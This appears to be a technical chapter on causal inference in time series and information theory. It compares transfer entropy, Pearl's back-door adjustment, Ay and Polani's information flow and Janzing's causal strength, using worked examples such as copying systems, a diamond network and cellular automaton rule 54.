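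Knowing the order of events rules out some competing causal explanations. Suppose X affects Z and Z affects Y, and each link copies a binary value with an error one time in ten. The reversed chain, from Y through Z to X with the same error rates, has the same joint distribution. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the reversed one. If X happened before Y, the reversed chain is impossible. Time order doesn't distinguish the copying system from the inverting one, however, because every arrow in both already points forward in time.

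### Hidden causes and missing arrows

Authors most often assume causal sufficiency, which Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, define as the absence of hidden variables that influence more than one of the observed variables. When this assumption fails, two recorded series that differ only in when they receive a hidden bit can show a full bit of transfer entropy, as in the previous section. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) calls causal sufficiency the "critical bridge" from Granger causality to direct mechanisms. An unrecorded intermediate step doesn't violate causal sufficiency, because it is not a common cause.

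Causal sufficiency is a strong assumption to make about a brain or a climate. Runge (2016), in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems*, considers it unrealistic in most cases, and so uses "causal" only relative to the measured processes.

Some methods don't assume that every common cause has been measured. Butler and colleagues describe one, LPCMCI, which tests many conditional independences and draws a double-headed arrow between two variables when a hidden common cause links them. The arrow doesn't identify the hidden cause, so the size of an effect is harder to estimate. The extra computation also usually limits the method to a modest number of variables.

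Under the causal Markov condition, once the values of a variable's parents in the causal graph are known, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. This allows the joint distribution to split into one factor per variable. It also justifies reading a dependence as a sign of some causal connection.

The condition can fail for the analyst's graph even when no variable is missing. This happens with the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, where too short a history gave a false bit of transfer. The analyst's graph leaves out an arrow from Y's earlier value to its next one, so the next value still depends on X once its supposed parent is known.

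### Adjusting for a common cause

An analyst can estimate the effect of X on Y without measuring every common cause in the system. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, a set of measured variables Z is sufficient if none of them is an effect of X and together they block every back-door path, which is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks the path. But if two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable, the path is already blocked, and conditioning on the variable or on one of its effects opens it. This is how conditioning on an exclusive-or produced a false bit in the previous section.

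If Z satisfies the criterion, the back-door formula gives the interventional distribution:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), with the sum over all values z.

Ordinary conditioning gives P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) P(z|x), which differs from the back-door formula only in its weights. Conditioning weights each group z by its share of the cases where X happened to be x, while the back-door formula weights it by its share of the whole population.

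A medical example from *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows how much the weights can matter. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which nobody records. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Physicians usually prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure and seldom to the rest. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. The model's probabilities imply these figures:

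| | High blood pressure | Normal blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 23.75% | 76.25% |
| Share of treated patients | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| Share of untreated patients | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Survival with the drug | 100% | 1.6% |
| Survival without the drug | 70% | 30.7% |

Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. An analyst who knows that the physicians decide by blood pressure can adjust for it:

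P(survival | do(drug)) = 1 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625 = 0.25,

P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.7 × 0.2375 + 0.307 × 0.7625 = 0.40.

Survival would therefore be 25% if everyone received the drug and 40% if nobody did. Intervening directly in the model's mechanisms gives the same values. The treated patients did well because the physicians had mostly given the drug to people it helps.

Resistance is hidden, although it influences both blood pressure and survival. Causal sufficiency therefore fails for the three recorded variables, but adjusting for blood pressure is still exact. The only back-door path runs from the drug to blood pressure, then to resistance, then to survival, and blood pressure blocks it. The analyst needs to know that resistance affects the prescription only through blood pressure, and the table doesn't contain that information.

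*Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (2012) extends the back-door criterion to graphs in which each node is a whole time series. Its condition applies to back-door paths from the source to the target, and also to those from the source to any series that influences the target.

### Influences that leave no dependence

The Markov condition lets an analyst infer a causal connection from a dependence. Inferring a missing arrow from an independence requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. Faithfulness can fail when effects along different paths cancel exactly. *Causality for VARMA processes with instantaneous effects* (2025) gives the standard linear case, in which X affects Z both directly and through Y. If each unit of X adds 2 to Y, each unit of Y adds 3 to Z, and each unit of X directly subtracts 6 from Z,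 the two effects cancel and X and Z are independent, although changing X while holding Y fixed would change Z.

The usual defence of faithfulness, that violations have probability zero, holds for coefficients that nobody has tuned. Ibeling and Icard cite the result that, for any fixed graph and any smooth distribution over the model's parameters, the unfaithful cases have measure zero. But a thermostat is designed to make the heating cancel the effect of the weather on a room's temperature, and the better it works, the less the temperature depends on the weather. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), a survey, describes faithfulness as untestable in practice.

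The exclusive-or of two fair coins is another case of cancellation. It hides each coin's separate influence, but only if both coins are exactly fair. If one coin lands 1 with probability 0.6 and the other is still fair, the fair coin gives 0.029 bits of information about the result, which an analyst with a few dozen observations would probably miss.

Deterministic copying also violates faithfulness. In the copying system, Xₜ is a copy of Yₜ₋₁, so it adds no information about Yₜ₊₁ once Y's past is known, even though there is an arrow from Xₜ to Yₜ₊₁. The argument that such violations have measure zero is weak here, because engineers build digital circuits to copy values without error.

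### Combinations that never occur

In the medical example, both blood-pressure groups contained treated and untreated patients. If the physicians had prescribed the drug to every patient with high blood pressure, the back-door formula would still have required the survival rate of untreated patients with high blood pressure, but there would have been no such patients. Positivity is the condition that every relevant combination of values occurs. The hidden-bit example violates positivity even when someone measures Z, because no record shows the value of Y when X differs from the earlier bit of Z.

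Ay and Polani explain that interventional probabilities exist even for combinations that never occur, because they come from mechanisms and not from observations. Janzing and colleagues assume that these mechanisms are known, but warn that how they behave for such combinations cannot be learned from observational data, even when the correct causal graph is known.

Ay and Polani give another example, in which the graph is the same and only the size of the effect is in doubt. X and Y both copy a fair coin W. In the first system, Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X when X and Y agree and is a fresh coin toss when they differ. X and Y never differ without an intervention, so the two systems have the same joint distribution. Setting X to 1 makes Z equal to 1 with certainty in the first system and with probability ¾ in the second.

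In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turn this into a lower bound on the error of a learner who sees only observations. The error is the fraction of possible interventions whose result the learner gets wrong. In the worst case, the expected error is at least half the largest disagreement between any two models that fit the observations perfectly. The only feature of the data that affects the bound is which combinations of parents' values have appeared. If some combinations never appear and the models disagree about them, more data of the same kind cannot reduce the bound to zero.

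Khanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited individual digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which labels based only on colour disagreed with them. Testing on held-out observations could not have revealed this disagreement, because colour and shape agreed there too.

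Positivity is easier to meet in a system that visits many of its possible states. Runge notes that if a time series covers a system's whole state space, an analyst can to some extent recover causal effects by treating the visited states as if someone had imposed them at random. The copying system does not meet this condition because it visits only two of its four states.

### How often someone records the system

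Arrows in a time-series graph connect one recorded moment to another, so the interval between recordings has to be short enough to separate a cause from its effect. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) describes a system in which X affects Y one second later, and Y affects X one second after that. If the system is recorded every two seconds, both effects can fall within a single time point and appear as strong instantaneous links in both directions, so the analyst can no longer use time order to tell cause from effect.

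With copying and inverting, missing observations can hide the difference between the systems even from an experimenter who intervenes. From any of the four states, two rounds of copying return both values to where they started, and so do two rounds of inverting. The two systems therefore have the same two-step transition matrix. An experimenter who imposed every state but looked only two steps later would see no difference between them, and would conclude that X never affects Y in either.

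Butler and colleagues add that moderately thinning a record can help, because it smooths out random fluctuations. When the sampling interval is too long, some methods recover the direction of an instantaneous link by making assumptions about the form of the mechanism. VARLiNGAM assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian random inputs. TiMINo assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise, and returns "do not know" when no such model fits or several fit equally well.

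### When covariances are enough

In one class of systems, the passage from observation to intervention is a short formula. Chibbaro and colleagues consider linear systems in which the next state is a matrix A times the present state, plus fresh noise. If every variable is recorded, the average response of the system t steps after a small push is

R(t) = Aᵗ = Cₜ C₀⁻¹,

where C₀ is the matrix of covariances between the variables at one moment and Cₜ the matrix of covariances between their values t steps apart. Both come from an undisturbed record.

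In one version of their example, which has three variables, x drives both y and z, and neither y nor z affects the other. With their default parameters, y and z have a correlation of about 0.36, which comes entirely from x. The formula still correctly gives zero response of z to a push on y at every delay.

Each assumption above has a counterpart here. Observing every variable ensures causal sufficiency, and linearity lets us infer the response to a push of any size from small natural fluctuations. The noise keeps the variables from being exact functions of one another, so C₀ has an inverse. In the copying and inverting systems, X and Y always add up to 1, so C₀ has no inverse and the formula does not apply.

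### Do Granger's and Pearl's analyses coincide?

In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) review a theory of emergence whose quantities depend only on the joint distribution of a system's present and later states. They allow an interventional reading if that distribution comes from interventions and the system meets further conditions, which a footnote names as faithfulness and the causal Markov condition. In the next paragraph, they attribute the gap between correlation and causation to hidden variables and make the broad claim that "if all the relevant variables are measured, then Granger- and Pearl-type analyses coincide". They conclude there that the limitation is one of measurement in practice, without mentioning the footnote's conditions again.

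Without those conditions, the copying system is a counterexample. The record contains both of its variables at every step, without error. A Granger analysis finds no influence in either direction, but intervening on either variable completely determines the other's next value.

The result doesn't depend on the opposite starting states, which a defender could argue must come from a hidden common cause. Suppose two independent fair coins decide the starting states instead. All four states then occur across many runs, and an analyst can fill in every row of the transition matrix and see that Y copies X. The transfer entropy is still 0 when Y's history goes back two steps, because Yₜ₊₁ always equals Yₜ₋₁. The two analyses still disagree, even though positivity holds for the states and no common cause is hidden. Faithfulness is the condition that fails, so the claim should be stated together with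 its footnote.

The failure also occurs outside binary examples. Butler and colleagues give two equations in which X evolves chaotically and drives Y, while Y has no effect on X. Because the equations contain no noise, two successive values of Y are enough to work out X. Butler and colleagues conclude that a Granger test would wrongly report an influence from Y to X. Under the definition they use, which takes X's own past into account, that would happen only if the test used X's past imperfectly, since X's last value already determines its next one. With exact data, the test would instead miss the real influence of X on Y, because Y's past is enough to work out X and therefore to predict Y perfectly, so X's past adds nothing.

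*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves, under three axioms, that one series has a direct causal effect on another if and only if the first Granger-causes the second. The proof doesn't assume faithfulness and allows confounding among the candidate causes. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* proves a similar equivalence. Its proof that every real effect appears as Granger causality assumes causal sufficiency and a non-degeneracy condition. The copying record, in which each series exactly determines the other, is an extreme case of degeneracy.

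To illustrate such theorems, suppose that each copy in the copying system goes wrong with probability ε, independently of everything else. Y's next value is then two noisy copies away from Y's own past, but only one away from X's last value. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore h(2ε(1 − ε)) − h(ε), where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. If a fair coin sets X, the mutual information between that coin and Y's next value is 1 − h(ε).

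| Error rate of each copy | Transfer entropy from X to Y | Effect of setting X by a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1% | 0.06 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Any error rate above zero and below one half makes the transfer entropy positive, so both kinds of analysis show that X affects Y. But as the copying becomes more reliable, the effect of an intervention rises towards its maximum while the transfer entropy falls towards zero. Janzing and colleagues likewise observe that noise makes the transfer entropy of this system nonzero but does not give it the right size. Measuring every relevant variable can therefore be enough to find which variables influence which in a noisy system, but the size of a transfer entropy still does not measure the strength of the influence.

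## Information flow: computing with imposed values

In the copying system, transfer entropy is zero because it conditions on a history that already determines the next value. Ay and Polani designed information flow to avoid this problem. It has the same form as a conditional mutual information, but its probabilities describe what happens when someone sets the variables. Calculating it therefore requires experiments, knowledge of the mechanisms, or observational data that meet conditions such as the back-door criterion and positivity.

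### Dye in a river

Hydrologists trace a river's water by adding a dye or radioactive substance that doesn't normally occur there and looking for it downstream. Ay and Polani apply the same idea to information. An experimenter injects noise that is independent of everything else in the system, then measures the mutual information between the noise and other parts. If it is above zero, information has flowed from the injection to those parts.

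The comparison fails for amounts. Flows of water add up, so a trace of dye is enough to estimate how much water each channel carries when nobody disturbs the river. Flows of information don't add up in this way. If five cells all copy one fair coin, each has 1 bit of information about the coin, but the five together still have only 1 bit.

LuValle and colleagues ran experiments on cellular automata in which a fair coin decides whether to flip one cell. In a deterministic automaton with binary cells, a later cell scores 1 bit if the flip changes it and 0 if it doesn't. One flip can change many cells, but all the cells together provide at most 1 bit about the coin. LuValle and colleagues therefore treat the average score as a measure of how widely the flip's effect has spread, rather than as an amount of information in transit.

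Ay and Polani conclude that simply injecting noise is not a suitable direct measure of the flow in an undisturbed system. Their measure still uses imposed values, but weights the source's values by how often the source would take them without intervention.

### Causal independence

B is conditionally independent of A given S if, for someone who has observed S, also observing A doesn't change the probabilities of B. Ay and Polani define causal independence by replacing observing with setting. B is causally independent of A, imposing S, if

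p(b | do(a), do(s)) = Σ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′), do(s))

for every a, b and s, with the sum over all values a′. The right-hand side is an average over the values that A takes by itself once someone has set S to s. It doesn't depend on a, so the equation holds only if setting A to one value or another makes no difference to B.

Conditional independence concerns only combinations of a and s that occur, whereas causal independence also covers those that never do. Causal independence can therefore fail because of an influence that no observation would reveal. It is also directional. If X copies the result of a coin flip Z, then Z is causally independent of X even though X depends causally on Z.

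Ay and Polani prove that, on a causal graph, B is causally independent of A when S is imposed, for every choice of mechanisms, if and only if every path that follows the arrows from A to B passes through S. The corresponding criterion for conditional independence must also consider paths that run against the arrows, some of which conditioning can open. Ay and Polani find it striking that the causal criterion seems more intuitive, although observational quantities are easier to obtain.

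### The formula

Information flow measures in bits how far a system departs from causal independence:

I(A→B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) Σ p(a | do(s)) Σ p(b | do(a), do(s)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a), do(s)) / Σ p(a′ | do(s)) p(b | do(a′), do(s)) ].

The three outer sums run over s, a and b, and the one in the denominator runs over a′. An experimenter could carry out the calculation as follows:

1. Draw a value s as often as S takes it in the undisturbed system, and set S to it.
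2. Record how often A then takes each of its values.
3. In new runs, set S to s again, set A to values drawn with the frequencies from step 2, and record B.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the imposed values of A and the resulting values of B, and average it over s.

*A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2022) expresses information flow as a conditional mutual information under a constructed distribution, p(s) p(a|do(s)) p(b|do(a), do(s)). Information flow is therefore never negative and can't exceed 1 bit for a binary target.

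If S is empty, the formula measures the total effect of A on B along all routes. For a coin Z and its copies X and Y, the flow is 1 bit from Z to Y and 0 from X to Y. If S contains every other variable, the formula measures the direct effect. Lizier and Prokopenko point out that imposing values on B's other direct causes is enough, since this blocks every indirect route.

Ay and Polani illustrate the choice with a message that travels by two routes. Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits. Z copies one of them directly and receives the other through an intermediate variable Y. If Y is not imposed, the flow from X to Z is 2 bits. Imposing Y cuts off the bit that travels through it and leaves a direct flow of 1 bit.

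LuValle and colleagues use the same principle to test whether a group of cells retains a disturbance by itself. They flip one cell in the group and, at every later step, overwrite every cell outside the group with the value it would have had without the flip. Any remaining difference must have persisted inside the group, because the disturbance could not leave and come back.

However, information flow can miss an influence when S is empty. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a target that is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins. The total flow from either coin is 0, but it is 1 bit if the other coin's value is imposed.

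Ay and Polani show that imposing values makes no difference in a single chain of states, where each state depends only on the one before. The information flow from an earlier stretch of the chain to a later one equals the mutual information between them. The two quantities differ once the system has several interacting parts. Calcott's Python library *causalinfo* calculates both for small networks, but it becomes very slow with many variables because it computes their whole joint distribution.

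### The diamond network

Four binary variables form a diamond. W is a fair coin, X and Y both copy W, and Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y. Since X and Y always agree without intervention, Z is always 0. A constant has zero entropy, so Z has no mutual information with any variable, even when conditioned on others.

Suppose someone sets Y to 0. W is still a fair coin and X still copies it, so Z = X ⊕ 0, which equals W. If someone sets Y to 1, Z is the opposite of W. In both cases W determines Z completely, and each value of Z has an average probability of ½, so the logarithm in every term of the formula is log₂(1 / ½) = 1. The flow from W to Z imposing Y is therefore 1 bit.

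| Source and target | Variable known or imposed | Mutual information if known | Information flow if imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | none | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| X and Y | W | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| W and Z | none | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| W and Z | Y | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The 1 bit between X and Y comes from their common cause, so the information flow between them is correctly zero. W influences Z through both X and Y, but the two influences cancel exactly. W and Z therefore show no dependence when observed, and faithfulness fails. The total flow from W to Z is also 0, because setting W changes both copies together and Z stays at 0. The influence appears only when an intervention blocks one of the routes.

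Ay and Polani observe that imposing values on an intermediate variable can reduce an information flow, as with the message that took two routes, or increase it, as in the diamond. Information flow differs from water in this respect, since damming one of two branches cannot increase the amount of water that arrives downstream.

The diamond also shows that information flow has no chain rule. For ordinary mutual information, what X and Y together reveal about Z equals what X reveals plus what Y adds once X is known. The flow from the pair (X, Y) to Z is 0 bits, because the values the pair takes without intervention always give Z = 0. The flow from X alone is also 0, since setting X leaves Y a fair coin. But the flow from Y when X is imposed is 1 bit, so the two parts sum to more than the flow from the pair. Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, attributes the lack of a chain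 rule to using interventions instead of ordinary conditioning.

### When another input controls the effect

Ay and Polani also use the diamond's arrows in their example of two systems with the same record but effects of different sizes. In the plain version, Z always copies X. In the mediated version, Z is a fresh coin toss whenever X and Y differ. The conditional mutual information between X and Z given Y is 0 in both versions.

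In the plain version, the flow from X to Z imposing Y is 1 bit. For the mediated version, suppose that someone sets Y to 0. X still copies W, so it is 0 half the time, and then Z is certainly 0. In the other half, X is 1 and Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Overall, Z is 0 with probability ¾, which gives it an entropy of 0.81 bits. Once X is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits half the time and 1 bit the other half, or 0.5 bits on average. The flow is the difference:

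0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

Setting Y to 1 gives the same result. The drop from 1 bit to 0.31 measures how much Y limits X's control over Z.

The total flow from X to Z in the mediated version is smaller still. If someone sets X and leaves Y alone, Y is a fair coin and Z equals X with probability ¾, so the flow is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. The difference between 0.19 and 0.31 bits arises because imposing Y also makes its value known, which shows whether Z will copy X or be set by a coin toss. The difference is not an indirect effect, since X has only one route to Z. Subtracting a direct flow from a total flow therefore doesn't give the size of the indirect effect.

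### Rule 54 and its gliders

Lizier and Prokopenko's cellular automaton is a larger test. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three binary cells have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, each with a number. Under rule 54, a cell changes state if at least one of its neighbours is 1 and stays the same if both are 0.

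Much of the row settles into a background that repeats in space and time. Some of its cells alternate between 0 and 1, and the others repeat the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1. Small disturbances called gliders travel across this background and collide. Researchers who study computation in cellular automata regard gliders as carrying information from one part of the row to another.

Lizier and Prokopenko ran 10,000 cells for 600 steps and measured the influence of each cell on the next state of the cell to its right. For information flow, they imposed the present states of the target cell and its other neighbour. They estimated the interventional probabilities from the record with the back-door formula, to rely as little as possible on knowing the rule.

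| Measure, one cell to the right | History of the target | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 16 steps | 0.080 bits |
| Conditional transfer entropy | 16 steps | 0.193 bits |
| Conditional transfer entropy | 1 step | 0.521 bits |
| Information flow | does not apply | 0.523 bits |

The rule explains the size of the flow. If the right neighbour is 1, the target changes state regardless of the left neighbour. If the right neighbour is 0, whether the target changes depends only on the left neighbour. The average flow is therefore the probability that the right neighbour is 0, multiplied by the entropy of the left neighbour. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s it would be 0.5 bits, and the measured 0.523 bits corresponds to about 48% of the cells being 1.

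Lizier and Prokopenko also calculated local values, which are the log ratios for single events before averaging. In the repeating background, the local transfer entropy is close to zero, while the local information flow stays high.

A glider interrupts the repetition, so a cell's past predicts the wrong next state. The neighbour on the side the glider is coming from supplies the missing information, and the local conditional transfer entropy from that neighbour reaches 9.22 bits. Since the rule is deterministic, this means the cell's next state had a probability of only about 1 in 600 given its own past and its other neighbour.

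The local information flow never exceeds 1.07 bits, and it is no higher in the gliders than in the background because it depends only on the present states of three cells, and the same combinations of states occur in both. Imposing the present states of the target and its other neighbour also removes any influence of the longer past, against which a glider stands out. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore consider transfer entropy closer to what people usually mean by information transfer, and suggest that a version of information flow for larger structures might detect gliders.

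### Transfer from a cell that cannot be a cause

A cell can affect only itself and its immediate neighbours in one step. Lizier and Prokopenko nevertheless found substantial transfer entropy from cells two places away, with local values of up to 6 bits and a pattern much like the one for immediate neighbours. This occurs because the distant cell's state is correlated with that of the cell in between, which does affect the target. It can't be a direct signal from the distant cell, since that would have to travel faster than the automaton allows.

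Information flow and conditional transfer entropy both correctly give zero once the analyst imposes or conditions on the nearer cells. Lizier and Prokopenko could compute conditional transfer entropy from the record alone. But the record lacked some of the combinations of five neighbouring cells that information flow requires, so they had to take the missing probabilities from the rule.

This result explains the recommended order of analysis. An analyst should first use information flow, where possible, to establish which variables directly affect the target. Transfer entropy from those variables, with as long a history as the data allow, then shows how the system uses its causal connections to store and transmit information. Transfer entropy from any other variable measures only a correlation.

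In an automaton, the rule already identifies the causes. In a brain or a market, an analyst often can neither intervene nor meet the conditions for the back-door formula. Lizier and Prokopenko propose conditional transfer entropy as a substitute in such cases, and the near-equality of 0.521 and 0.523 bits supports them for rule 54. They give three conditions for the two measures to agree:

- The target's history includes exactly those past states that directly affect its next one.
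- Every combination of the source and the target's other causes occurs in the record.
- Observing the other causes gives the same probabilities for the source as setting them would.

Rule 54 nearly satisfies the last condition. Imposing values on the other two cells can't affect the source, because all three states belong to the same time step, and the mutual information between the source and those two cells is only 0.01 bits. The mutual information is 0.03 bits for rule 110 and 0.13 bits for rule 18, so the approximation should be less accurate for those rules.

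Conditional transfer entropy can miss a cause altogether if the record lacks an important combination of events. In Lizier and Prokopenko's example, a short circuit starts a fire if there is flammable material nearby, but an overturned oil stove can also start one. If nobody ever observes a short circuit near flammable material without some other trigger, conditional transfer entropy cannot reveal the link between the short circuit and the fire.

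The substitute also requires the analyst to condition on the right set of causes, which is often what the analysis is meant to find. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest building this set by repeatedly adding the source with the most statistically significant transfer entropy, given those already chosen. They left testing this method for later work. It would fail at the first step if the target were the exclusive-or of two fair coins, since neither coin by itself has any transfer entropy to the target.

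### A longer imposed history

Ay and Polani present the copying system as a case where information flow succeeds and transfer entropy fails. They measure the flow from Y to X while imposing X's history from time 1 to time k, to match the history that transfer entropy conditions on. Their 2006 preprint reports a flow of 1 bit without restricting k, but the formula gives 1 bit only for k = 1.

In the copying system, Xₜ₊₁ = Yₜ and Yₜ₊₁ = Xₜ. Suppose first that k = 1, so someone sets only X₁. Setting X₁ doesn't affect Y₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X₂ copies Y₁. Each value of X₂ follows with certainty from a value of Y₁ and has an average probability of ½, so the flow is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit.

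Now let k = 2, so the intervention sets X₁ to x₁ and X₂ to x₂. Y₂ copies X₁, so it equals x₁. The formula weights the values of Y₂ by p(y₂ | do(x₁), do(x₂)), which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for the other value. X₃ copies Y₂, so it also equals x₁. The numerator and denominator in the logarithm are therefore both 1, and the flow is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The flow is also 0 for every larger k, because Yₖ copies the imposed value of Xₖ₋₁.

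Y still determines X's next value completely. Setting Y₂ to the opposite of x₁ would change X₃. But the formula gives that intervention a weight of zero, because Y₂ would never take that value by itself when X₁ is x₁. With k = 2 or more, information flow is therefore 0 for both the copying and the inverting system, so it no longer distinguishes them.

When copies sometimes go wrong, imposing two or more steps of X leaves Yₖ one noisy copy away from an imposed value and Xₖ₊₁ two copies away. The flow then equals the transfer entropy of the noisy copying system. Imposing only the latest step makes the flow equal to the effect of setting the source by a fair coin. At an error rate of 1%, imposing a second step therefore reduces the flow from 0.92 to 0.06 bits.

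Imposing only the target's direct causes, as Lizier and Prokopenko do, avoids the problem in the copying system. It doesn't always help, because one direct cause can determine another. Janzing and colleagues consider a fair coin Z, a variable X that copies Z with error rate ε, and a variable Y that is the exclusive-or of X and Z. Z is the only other direct cause of Y, so it has to be imposed. X then differs from Z with probability ε, and the flow from X to Y is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The flow is 0.47 bits at an error rate of 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and 0 when the copying is perfect. Yet Y could not be 0 for both values of Z without the arrow from X.

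The same example contradicts the statement in Ay and Polani's preprint that zero flow implies causal independence if every imposed value has a positive probability. With perfect copying, both values of Z occur and the flow from X to Y is 0, but setting X to the opposite of Z changes Y from 0 to 1. The implication also requires every value of the source to have a positive probability after each imposition. The converse holds without this extra condition, so a positive flow always means that there is a path along the arrows from source to target that avoids the imposed variables.

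Janzing and colleagues also object that the result depends on how the causes influence each other. Suppose X is the fair coin and Z is the noisy copy. The joint distribution and the mechanism of Y are the same as before, but setting Z no longer affects X. X remains a fair coin, so the flow from X to Y is 1 bit at any error rate. This dependence conflicts with one of their postulates, that a measure of causal strength should not depend on the arrow between the causes.

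Ay and Polani describe information flow as a measure of the "visible" contribution of a causal effect. On that reading, a source that cannot vary once the other variables are set makes no visible contribution, so a value of zero is defensible. But a zero flow does not show that the source has no effect on the target, and the preprint uses the measure to test for such an effect when it separates copying from inverting. An analyst who wants to detect influence should check that the source can still vary after the other variables are set, or set the source independently.

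### An alternative without interventions

Ay has since criticised the measure he helped to create, writing that it remains unclear how far a quantity based on disturbing a system describes the flows in the undisturbed one. His 2020 alternative returns to ordinary conditioning but restricts what the analyst may condition on. Suppose Z has inputs X and Y. If the mechanism of Z responds identically to two values of X for every value of Y, Ay groups those values and conditions on the group instead of the exact value.

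In the copying system, X's next value depends only on Y. X's history makes no difference, so all its histories form a single group, and conditioning on that group has no effect. The measure is then the mutual information between Y's present value and X's next one, which is 1 bit for any history length k. In the inverting system, X's own last value determines its next one, and the measure is 0. The measure therefore distinguishes the two systems for every k.

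Ay's measure also has a chain rule. Suppose Z copies Y, and X always happens to equal Y. If the analyst considers X first, the ordinary chain rule assigns 1 bit to X and 0 to Y. Ay's version assigns 0 to X and 1 bit to Y, because the mechanism of Z does not depend on X.

The new measure still depends on causal knowledge, because forming the groups requires knowing how the mechanism responds to every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. Records alone can't supply this knowledge, since the copying and inverting systems have identical records. Ay defines the measure only for networks with several inputs and one output, and leaves the extension to general causal networks for future work.

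In the diamond network, the chain rule requires the contributions of X and Y to add up to the mutual information between the pair and Z, which is 0 because Z never varies. Neither contribution can be negative, so both are 0, even though setting either input alone to the opposite value would change Z.

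## Causal strength: cutting an arrow

Setting a variable from outside changes what all its effects receive, so measuring the strength of one arrow requires a more local intervention. Janzing and colleagues propose cutting the arrow itself, which changes only what the target receives from the source. They define causal strength as the distance, in bits, between the system's joint distributions before and after the cut.

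A causal graph with all its mechanisms is enough to predict the result of every intervention. Janzing and colleagues also want a number for an arrow's strength, because anyone who draws a graph has to decide which weak influences to leave out.

### How the cut works

Suppose X affects Y, and Z stands for all of Y's other direct causes. Janzing and colleagues think of the arrow from X to Y as a wire that carries X's value. The procedure is as follows:

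1. Cut the wire, leaving X, Z and every mechanism as they are.
2. Feed the open end at Y with a value x′, drawn as often as X takes that value but independently of everything else.
3. Let Y's mechanism respond to x′ and the actual value of Z.
4. Compare the new joint distribution with the old one.

The new distribution is

P_cut(x, y, z) = P(x, z) Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′), with the sum over all values x′.

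The comparison uses relative entropy, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the average number of extra bits that a code designed for Q needs when the data follow P. Causal strength is therefore

C(X→Y) = D(P‖P_cut) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ].

The choice of input in step 2 comes from picturing the arrow as a wire. An attacker who cuts the wire and wants to go unnoticed can see how often each value of X arrives, but not how those values relate to Z. If someone cuts several arrows, each open end gets its own independent draw, as if from separate attackers who could not communicate.

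### Ignoring an arrow and cutting it

Janzing and colleagues illustrate cutting an arrow with a vaccine example. X is a patient's decision to get vaccinated, Y is infection, and Z is age. Elderly patients ask for the vaccine more often because they are more afraid of infection, but the vaccine often fails to protect them. Cutting the arrow from X to Y corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention.

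To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that half the patients are elderly:

| | Younger | Elderly |
|---|---|---|
| Share who choose the vaccine | 20% | 80% |
| Infection rate with the vaccine | 10% | 40% |
| Infection rate without it | 50% | 50% |
| Infection rate when patients choose | 42% | 42% |
| Infection rate when doses are random | 30% | 45% |

Ignoring the arrow means leaving it out of the graph and predicting infection from age alone, using the observed rate of 42% for both groups. This loses the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z), which is 0.046 bits here. Cutting the arrow replaces the observed rates with 30% and 45%, the rates under random distribution, and gives a causal strength of 0.071 bits. The formula for ignoring the arrow weights the values of X by P(x′|z), while the formula for cutting it weights them by P(x′). Ordinary conditioning and the back-door formula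 differ in the same kind of way.

The causal strength of 0.071 bits measures the effect of breaking the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it. It doesn't measure the difference between vaccinating everyone, which would give an infection rate of 25%, and vaccinating nobody, which would give 50%. Causal strength also has no sign, so it can't be used to tell whether breaking the link would make things better or worse. In this example, distributing the vaccine at random would lower the overall infection rate from 42% to 37.5%, because more doses would reach the patients they protect.

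### A lower bound from observations

Janzing and colleagues prove that the two quantities always differ by a term that cannot be negative:

C(X→Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + D[ P(Y|Z) ‖ P_cut(Y|Z) ].

The added term measures how much the cut changes the distribution of Y for each value of Z. In the vaccine example, it is 0.025 bits. It is 0 if X and Z are independent, because P(x′|z) then equals P(x′). If Z determines X, the conditional mutual information is 0, so the added term equals the causal strength.

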